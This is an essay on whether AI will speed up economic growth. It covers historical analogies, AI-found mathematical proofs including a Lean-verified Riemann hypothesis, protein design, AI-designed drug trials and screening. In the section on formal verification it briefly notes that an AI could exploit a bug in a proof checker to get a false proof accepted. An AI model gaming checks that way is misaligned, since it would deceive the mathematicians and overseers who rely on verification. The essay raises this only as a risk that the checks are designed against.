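The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own small motor. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* describes how, without the shafts, architects could design lighter, single-story buildings and managers could arrange machines in the order that materials moved through them. Firms also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people, which they learned to do largely by trial and error.

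Computers have improved far faster than motors ever did. Charles Jones cites a 100-million-fold rise in transistors per desktop since the 1970s, or about 45 per cent a year for 50 years. Over the same period, American output per person grew about 2 per cent a year, which raised it only about 2.7-fold.

This has two possible explanations. David's account suggests that the gains arrive after a delay. Charles Jones's explanation is weak links, which would keep the gains small for much longer. Delay can't fully explain the case of computers, because they have had half a century, which is longer than electricity needed, and they brought nothing comparable to the change electricity made in the factory.

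However, steady growth doesn't prove that these technologies achieved little. Without electricity and computers, growth might have fallen well below 2 per cent. If AI also keeps growth from falling, it could be enormously important without ever speeding growth up.

### Kurzweil's economic forecasts

In a 2001 essay, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made one of the first numerical forecasts of how information technology would speed up growth. He argued that the American economy could safely grow faster than 3.5 per cent a year, which policy makers then treated as the limit, and that the underlying rate would keep accelerating. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, early in the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be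 shallow and short, but the one that began about seven years after his essay was the deepest since the Great Depression.

More than 20 years ago, the economist Arnold Kling, who was sympathetic to Kurzweil's ideas, worked out what they would mean for public finances. He wrote that if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its level when he was writing, the economy would have grown faster than the cost of pensions and health care. Output per person rose by about 60 per cent, according to FAI's figures.

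Kurzweil acknowledges the puzzle in a 2024 book and attributes it to the way we measure output. In 1963 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology paid $3.1 million for a computer, and GDP counted all of it. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP, and much of what people do on it is free. Kurzweil estimates the value of social media to Americans by pricing the hours they spend on it, and gets more than $1 trillion a year, compared with about $36 billion of advertising revenue.

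Even if that estimate is right, growth would still have fallen well short of the forecast 3.5 per cent. A trillion dollars was about 5 per cent of American GDP in 2019. Spread over 15 years, it would have added a third of a percentage point to annual growth. FAI suggests a simpler explanation for the shortfall, that each further improvement in computing is worth less to people than the last.

Computers kept improving at an extraordinary pace, as Kurzweil expected, but he was wrong to assume that output would follow. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of what AI would be like in 2026 had a similar result. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, calls the forecast's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but finds that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Both forecasters predicted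 the technology much better than its effects, though two is a small sample.

### The argument from diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor turn David's history into a general argument about AI. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, not that its effects will be small. After researchers invent a better AI method, developers have to build products with it, people have to decide to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Each step has its own speed limit, and the last usually takes decades.

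Narayanan and Kapoor compare two systems that learn from experience. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other games, became better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, but developing them took more than two decades because it was unsafe to put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to collect data. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so an AI can't learn it from documents and may have to learn it separately in each firm. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the economic effects will be gradual even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

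This argument is most persuasive for driving, medicine and other work where mistakes are dangerous. It is less persuasive for software, where an AI can try something, see it fail and try again with little harm.

The 2025 essay said little about recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI. It allowed that this might speed up AI methods without limit, but considered a gradual increase in automation more likely. By July 2026, Narayanan had added an explicit condition, arguing in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example from recursive self-improvement. Narayanan still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. New medical treatments, for instance, would still need trials that can take 10 to 15 years.

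In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). The first question on STABL's agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

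The quadrant in the title comes from a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to using it seriously. Kapoor and colleagues do both, and criticise people who identify an obstacle and stop there. Clinical trials may hold back AI-designed drugs, for example, but the next question is how to make the trials faster. The 2025 essay argued that people could keep AI under control without drastic policy interventions. The 2026 article says adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change".

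The central claim of both papers is that people and organisations will determine the pace of change. But if reform can speed up drug trials, the 40 years that factories took to benefit from electricity are not a fixed limit, and history is a weaker guide to how long AI will take. If recursive self-improvement might also break the historical pattern, researchers need to find out how close it is, and they can't learn that from the history of electrification.

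### What earlier technologies could not do

Critics reply that no earlier technology could do research or replace human labour in general. A dynamo could not work out a better factory layout, whereas a capable AI could plan much of the reorganisation needed to adopt it. It might also require less reorganisation, because a firm could give it the same instructions and software as a remote employee.

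*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything that people do, and do it better. The argument is that jobs will remain only if it can't. The blogger has yet to hear a reason why it couldn't, and suggests that AI could learn almost any task if enough people were paid to record themselves doing it and the next model were trained on the recordings.

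That puts too much weight on the end point. Two people who agree that AI will eventually do every task could still expect very different growth rates if one thinks it will take 10 years and the other thinks it will take 80. The recordings might also not help much with jobs where the hard cases are rare or customers want a person.

So far AI hasn't replaced labour in general. The journalist Derek Thompson cites the AI researcher François Chollet's observation that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision. This fits the view that AI is like earlier technologies, but we would also expect it if AI were partway to replacing people.

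### How to choose an analogy

Each analogy comes with its own forecast:

| If AI resembles | Growth would |
|---|---|
| Computers | Stay near 2% a year per person in rich countries |
| Electricity | Change little for decades, until firms reorganise |
| The Industrial Revolution, adding three points | Reach about 6% a year worldwide |
| The Industrial Revolution, multiplying by ten | Reach about 30% a year worldwide |
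| The start of farming or industry, in Hanson's account | Double output in about ten weeks |

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, compares AI with bureaucracy. Because AI resembles each of the things it has been compared with in some respects, people can usually find an analogy that supports what they already believe, and pointing out further similarities rarely changes anyone's mind.

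A better way to choose a historical comparison is to ask what caused the earlier pattern and whether that cause is present again. Growth sped up over thousands of years because extra output supported more people, whose ideas raised output further. That history is relevant to AI if spending on AI researchers produces useful ideas outside computing, including in fields that need experiments. If it doesn't, the right comparison is von Foerster's population curve, which failed because population growth stopped rising with output.

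Electricity was slow to raise productivity because old factories were not laid out for it. If AI is being held back in the same way, new firms that organise all their work around AI should far outperform established ones in the same industry. If they do no better, old ways of organising work are not the main obstacle, and weak links or the limits of AI itself become the more likely explanation.

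## What AI has discovered in mathematics and games

Mathematics provides direct evidence of what AI might discover, while earlier technologies are only an indirect guide because none of them could do research. In 2026 AI systems answered several questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and computers could check many of the answers.

### The results of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Result found with AI | Open since |
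|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | 1946 |
| 8 September | Smooth fluid flows can blow up (the Navier–Stokes problem) | A prize problem since 2000 |
| October | OpenAI's release of 706 results | Various dates |
| Autumn | Zeros of the zeta function lie within 3/8 of the critical line | 1859, as part of the Riemann hypothesis |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | 1859 |
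| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s |

Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number grows barely faster than n. AI disproved this conjecture 80 years later, as the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. For arbitrarily large n, some arrangements have at least n^c such pairs, where c is a fixed number above 1.

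In AI's first Navier–Stokes result, a fluid's speed becomes infinite while an outside force acts on it. The mathematician Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had since used AI heavily to obtain a similar result without an outside force.

The theorem VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent and the determinant, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The permanent adds up every product that takes one entry from each row and each column. The determinant does the same but gives half of the products a minus sign. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products, but the minus signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant in a few thousand steps. The theorem rules out an efficient shortcut for the permanent by showing that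 the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic released a proof first and OpenAI followed, both with formal versions.

These successes show that AI can now find proofs that people had not found, including for problems that many of the best mathematicians had attempted. We can't tell from a list of successes how many problems the same systems failed to solve.

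### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have known since 1896 that about one in every ln n of the whole numbers near n is prime. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the resulting estimate of the number of primes up to n is off by at most about √n, apart from a slowly growing factor, as Aaronson explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where this function equals zero lies on one "critical line".

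Earlier in the autumn, AI had proved that these zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. The partial result guarantees that the estimate of this count is off by at most roughly 10³⁵, or one part in a thousand. The full hypothesis guarantees an error of at most roughly 10²⁰.

Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. According to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026), he used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. Instead of an ordinary paper, he published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. An attempt to write out the argument in words had passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it unreadable.

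*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. Number theory provides an upper limit on how far a weighted count of primes can rise above its expected value. The limit holds throughout certain long ranges of numbers.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would make the count break that limit somewhere in those ranges, so no such zero exists.
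3. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there can't be any on the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. The argument also covers a broader family of functions, so it proves one form of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

According to Zador in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao had suggested in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields, and in October that it was beyond current AI. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes that existing kinds of mathematics seem to have been enough for the proof. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of moves.

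The length of the original proof is weak evidence for that comparison, because most of that length was unnecessary. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Mathematicians may also find new connections in the argument once they have read more of it.

Alpöge contributed to the proof by choosing the problem and supplying early ideas, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, says he can't tell how much of Alpöge's success with AI comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. That uncertainty makes it harder to predict what other people could do with the same systems.

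### What a formal proof guarantees

Lean's core is a small program called the kernel, which accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from theorems it has already accepted, so the reader doesn't need to trust the author or follow the argument. Mathematicians who use Lean share Mathlib, a library of standard definitions and theorems.

The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. They had checked four things:

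- Experts in number theory and Lean had carefully examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

The third check guards against a program that proves an easier theorem and gives it a famous name. The fourth guards against bugs in Lean. Aaronson points out that such bugs have let people prove that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit one. But a false proof could fool all the checkers only if each of them had a flaw. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Aaronson adds that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have failed.

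Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the fastest checker got through the whole proof in under four minutes on 64 processor threads. A few checks ran into problems. For example, five of the 175,187 files exceeded one checker's step limit, but passed when Sutherland raised it. Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and found no errors.

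No computer can check that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains each condition in the twenty or so lines that state Alpöge's theorems. In two of the statements about the broader family of functions, changing a strict inequality to "at least" would include zeros off the critical line and make the statement false. Alpöge's release supplied the statements about the broader family, so they need more careful reading than the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already had that statement in 2025, according to *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

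Definitions inside the proof matter much less. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions critics who found some intermediate definitions vacuous, meaning they have no substance. That might make the argument harder to follow, but it can't make the final theorem false, because the theorem's statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the checkers have verified every step leading to it.

AI has also made formal proofs much faster to write. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper, but OpenAI did it in 17 hours. This comparison may somewhat overstate AI's advantage, since many computers may have worked in parallel during those hours. The estimate for people is also a guess, based on 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times as long for a research page. If it is ten times too high, the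 work would still take a person more than six years full-time.

Checking a proof by hand can be slow. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published a draft of a rival proof in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been examining the draft for months without settling whether it was right, whereas computers checked a vastly longer proof in a day. Vakil thought the draft was looking good, but it was more than 900 pages long, and Number 10 reports that it was still undergoing major revision. Calegari doubts that it will work, though he has never met Masullo, and he thinks Vakil should not have appeared to endorse it.

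### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." McBurnett had an even more extreme experience with OpenAI's October release, when he downloaded all the formal proofs that came with it and checked them by computer without understanding any of them.

Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Tao listed the November results by how "digested" they were, starting with a result about Euler's equations for frictionless fluids, which already had a human-readable proof, and ending with the Riemann hypothesis. In a lecture that summer, he argued that mathematicians should give less credit for finding proofs first and more for explaining them, checking them,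 and finding the "right proof" rather than the first one.

De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight. Ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, but other mathematicians can usually repair them because they understand the idea. On their view, 17 million lines of Lean aren't a proof. The dispute is partly about the word "proof", since the hypothesis is true and anyone can now build on it safely, whatever we call Alpöge's code. Their argument is stronger as an account of what mathematicians want from a proof, because it is hard to adapt a method that nobody understands to another problem.

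Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians filled a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

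This delay matters more if people do the next piece of research, because they may have to wait until they have understood the last result. An AI system can use a formally proved theorem straight away, and perhaps the method behind it too. If AI systems do the research, mathematics could keep accelerating while human understanding falls further behind.

### What the proof changed in practice

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had almost no practical effect so far. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects no sudden new technology from it. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The proof makes all of those theorems certain, but few of the people who use them had seriously doubted them. Aaronson adds that the earlier partial result already had most of the consequences for number theory.

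In 1976, for example, Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a large number is prime, which is sure to be right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Programmers adopted a randomised version without waiting for a proof, and they can make its chance of error as small as they like. Since 2002 there has also been a fast test that needs no unproved assumption. The new proof shows that Miller's original test is always right, but nobody has a reason to change their software because of it.

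Yates compares the hypothesis to the structure of the atom, which physicists studied long before anyone built a nuclear power station. The hypothesis may also lead to something useful, though nobody can yet name a likely application. Any application is more likely to come from new techniques than from the hypothesis itself, since people have been able to assume it is true for more than a century.

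### What Go and chess players learned from machines

Yates suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37". AlphaGo played that move in 2016 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Commentators took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and the match. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that, after the Navier–Stokes result, Buckmaster compared the moment to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. People have had years to study how machines play these games, so games offer some evidence about whether people learn from systems better than they are.

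Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied how human play in Go changed after superhuman programs appeared in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They compared 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. The quality of human play improved significantly after such programs appeared. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and the quality of those new moves improved.

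Players could raise the first measure by memorising the openings the programs play most often, without understanding much. The increase in new moves suggests that players did more than copy, although they could have copied some of those moves from a program at home. The study also compares two periods, so other changes in training could explain part of the improvement.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the internal workings of AlphaZero for patterns that corresponded to chess ideas people didn't already have. They kept a pattern only if another program could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions of the same kind.

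All four players did better the second time, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each test had only a dozen or so positions, so a gain of 6 points means solving one more position. There was no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions. The experiment is encouraging evidence that top players can learn an idea from a machine, but it can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could absorb.

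Go players can check what they have learned from AI more easily than mathematicians can. A player can have the program evaluate a move in seconds, and can find out by playing whether the lesson worked. Mathematicians can ask an AI to explain any step of a proof, as Rubinstein did, but nothing measures how well they have understood the whole proof. Although Go players improved, they did not catch up with the machines.

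### More papers than people can read

Yates argues that if AI can produce large numbers of proofs, the bottleneck in mathematics may shift from producing results to deciding which ones matter and explaining them to others.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already had to respond. Its two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each. The public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665 in November. The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It therefore introduced several experimental rules:

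- Authors may submit at most five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

Requiring a video makes it harder to submit a paper that no author understands, and making submissions public puts the authors' reputations at risk. Neither rule does much to reduce how much reviewers have to read. If submissions double and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has to spend twice as long reviewing or half as long on each paper, unless AI does part of the work. The number of submissions is also a poor measure of discovery. It can double because researchers are solving more problems, because they are dividing results into more papers, or because weak papers have become easier to write.

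Hiring committees face a similar problem, since a long publication list no longer shows that a candidate understands the work. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes how a group of theory faculty has urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

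The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, told the BBC that it had not decided whether to pay for a proof by AI, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work. Mathematicians have also begun to publish time-stamped Lean code to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The code settles who was first and whether the theorem is true, but publishing it gives mathematicians less reason to hurry with the explanation.

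### Why mathematics is a favourable case

An AI system that is usually wrong can still be useful if its answers can be checked cheaply and reliably. Suppose a system finds a correct proof once in every 10,000 attempts, and each attempt costs a dollar to produce and check. A proof then costs about $10,000, and nobody has to look at the failures. If each check required a $100,000 laboratory experiment, one discovery would cost about $1 billion at the same success rate.

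Errors in checking do as much damage as high costs. If the checker approved 1 per cent of the bad attempts, it would approve about 100 of them for every correct one, and somebody would have to sort through them by hand. Lean's error rate is low enough to avoid this. Developers can also use Lean in training, rewarding a model for each valid proof without paying anyone to grade its work.

Some software work shares these advantages, because a computer can test whether a program meets a complete specification. Most scientific questions have no formal statement like the one Mathlib gives for the Riemann hypothesis. For example, nobody can write down in Lean what it means for a drug to be safe, and even a good trial can give the wrong answer.

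Also, mathematicians had already stated the problems in the table precisely and persuaded their colleagues that they were worth solving. AI's success with them is therefore much weaker evidence that it can choose good questions, or invent a theory that changes which questions people ask.

A commenter on Aaronson's post wanted AI to move on to diseases and a workable fusion reactor, since the Riemann hypothesis "ain't going to pay the bills". Claude is a general-purpose system, so the skill at long arguments that helped it with number theory may well help it plan research in medicine or engineering, though a biologist would need more than four minutes to find out whether a plan was right.

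## What AI has changed in the experimental sciences and medicine

Testing a new drug takes longer than checking a formal proof by computer, because someone has to make the drug, give it to patients and wait. By late 2026, AI had measurably improved several steps of biological and medical research, but there was still little evidence that it brings more treatments to patients.

### Proteins designed by a general-purpose model

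Biologists usually design new proteins with specialised programs trained on biological data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes tests of whether general-purpose models can do this work with reasoning and ordinary computer code.

In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, very small proteins meant to attach to a chosen spot on another protein. The laboratory company Onava made 322 of them and tested whether they attached to their targets. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that 35 (10.9 per cent) did.

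| Target | What the target does in the body | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | Promotes inflammation | 18 |
| VEGF-A | Makes blood vessels grow | 8 |
| PD-L1 | Restrains immune cells, which helps some tumours | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | Passes growth signals to immune cells | 3 |
| TrkA | Helps nerves signal pain | 1 |

At the average rate, a laboratory that tests about 26 designs has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. TrkA was a much harder target. If a fifth of the designs were for TrkA, only about one in 64 of those bound, and a laboratory would need to test about 190 to have the same chance of success. Laboratories can test that many, so they can tolerate a low success rate at this step.

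GPT-6.2 proposed the protein shapes, but a specialised program called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids (the building blocks of a protein), and two others selected which designs to make. Even with this help, the success rate was lower than the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The comparison is rough because only three of the five targets were the same. OpenAI's newest internal model scores 43.7 per cent on a computer benchmark, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion, but nobody has yet confirmed that result in a laboratory.

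The models did better when they started from a protein that already worked. When OpenAI gave them a known structure and asked for a new sequence of amino acids, 62 per cent of the designs for VEGF-A bound to it. They did much worse at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. The best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.93 for a specialised program. OpenAI warns that the models may have memorised some of the structures in the computer benchmarks, because the structures were public.

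A protein that binds to its target is still far from being a medicine. The study gives no figures for how tightly the designs bind, how strongly they affect the target or whether they are toxic. A useful drug has to change what its target does, avoid affecting other proteins, last long enough in the body to work, and not provoke the immune system. It then has to pass tests in animals and several rounds of trials in people. OpenAI plans to test next whether the proteins do anything useful after binding.

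### AlphaFold's effect on laboratory work

AlphaFold has been available for longer, so researchers have had time to look for its effects. Its database covers more than 200 million proteins. In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a larger set of 1.1 billion predicted structures, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026).

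An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new protein structures determined by experiment, and that these were more likely to differ from known structures. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, cited the analysis in 2025. It is better evidence of how much more biologists discover than the number of predictions is. A predicted shape gives experimenters a first guess that helps them interpret their X-ray measurements, so AlphaFold seems to have made laboratory work more productive rather than just replacing it. Part of the difference may exist because laboratories that adopt new tools early were already more productive.

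Drug developers also need to know more than a protein's shape. AlphaFold can't predict whether blocking a certain protein will make patients better. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) argue in *AI in Science* that AI helps with some stages of research much more than others. They class AlphaFold as a strong aid to design, and see subtler benefits from tools that generate research questions.

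### AI-designed drugs in trials

Drug developers test a new drug in three phases. Phase 1 checks its safety in a small group, usually of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether it helps patients, and phase 3 is meant to confirm the benefit in a larger group.

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company that developed it, used one AI system to choose a protein to block and another to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that roughly 18 months passed between choosing the protein and choosing the molecule. Insilico estimates that conventional early discovery takes two and a half to four years.

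In a phase 2 trial in China, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres among those who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, the smallest change that matters to patients is about 80 millilitres. The result is promising, but each average comes from only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

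Phase 3 began in July 2026. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks, so the full results could not arrive before July 2027 even if everyone had joined on the first day. AI may have saved one to two and a half years of discovery, but the drug took more than five years to reach phase 3 after the company chose the molecule in early 2021.

The first systematic count, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, but only about 40 per cent in phase 2. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, the phase 1 figure comes from 21 successes among 24 molecules by the end of 2023. That looks like a real improvement on the historical rate, which the same paper gives as 40 to 65 per cent.

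The phase 2 result is much less clear. Only ten trials had finished, and four succeeded. The study describes this 40 per cent success rate as comparable to the historical average, while the data company PitchBook, quoted in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, compares it with a current average of 29 per cent. The results are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, so they can't distinguish a large improvement from none.

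AI-designed drugs do better in phase 1, possibly because most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and types of molecule, which are less likely to cause safety problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes this explanation to Bender and colleagues. Researchers would have to compare AI-designed drugs with conventional ones for similar targets to find out how much of the advantage comes from AI.

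Some AI-designed drugs have disappointed. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion Pharmaceuticals' REC-994 had limited benefits and that BenevolentAI made cuts after its lead drug failed. By contrast, Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib succeeded in two phase 3 trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*. The pill's designers relied heavily on physics simulations, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. In July, Takeda was still planning to apply for US approval, according to AJMC (2026). As of October, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

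### Breast cancer screening

AI can also improve medicine by doing existing work better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them find suspicious areas.

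| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Breast cancer screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. Interim results also showed that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings, according to ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

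The evidence is weaker for interval cancers, which appear between screenings. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent with AI. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The result met that criterion, but it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

Based on the figures in the table, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within the next two years. Finding them sooner may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Learning how many fall into each group will require longer follow-up.

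### Why faster discovery need not bring faster cures

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If a part that takes a share p of the time becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

times as fast. This is known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, of which discovery takes 4 and testing and approval take 8.

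| Discovery | Testing and approval | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | None |
| 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.4 times |
| None | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 times |
| None | 4 years | 4 years | 3 times |
| None | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 10 times |

*Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the usual time to develop a drug at 10 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years in clinical trials. Even if discovery were instant, the whole process would be only about 1.5 times as fast. The tenfold speedup that Amodei forecasts for biology would reach patients as new drugs only if testing also became much faster.

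Amdahl's law applies to the time it takes to develop one drug. The number of drugs can still rise if AI supplies more candidates to test at the same time. But each trial needs money, doctors and suitable patients, and if these stay scarce, the extra candidates will have to wait. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist Requarth repeats someone else's comparison of this to widening a motorway when the traffic is waiting at a toll booth.

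The history of drug development supports this worry. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of around 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, in reference to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips improve steadily.

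Drug researchers' tools improved enormously over the same period. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $10,000 by the time the article appeared. Chemists could also make and screen far more molecules.

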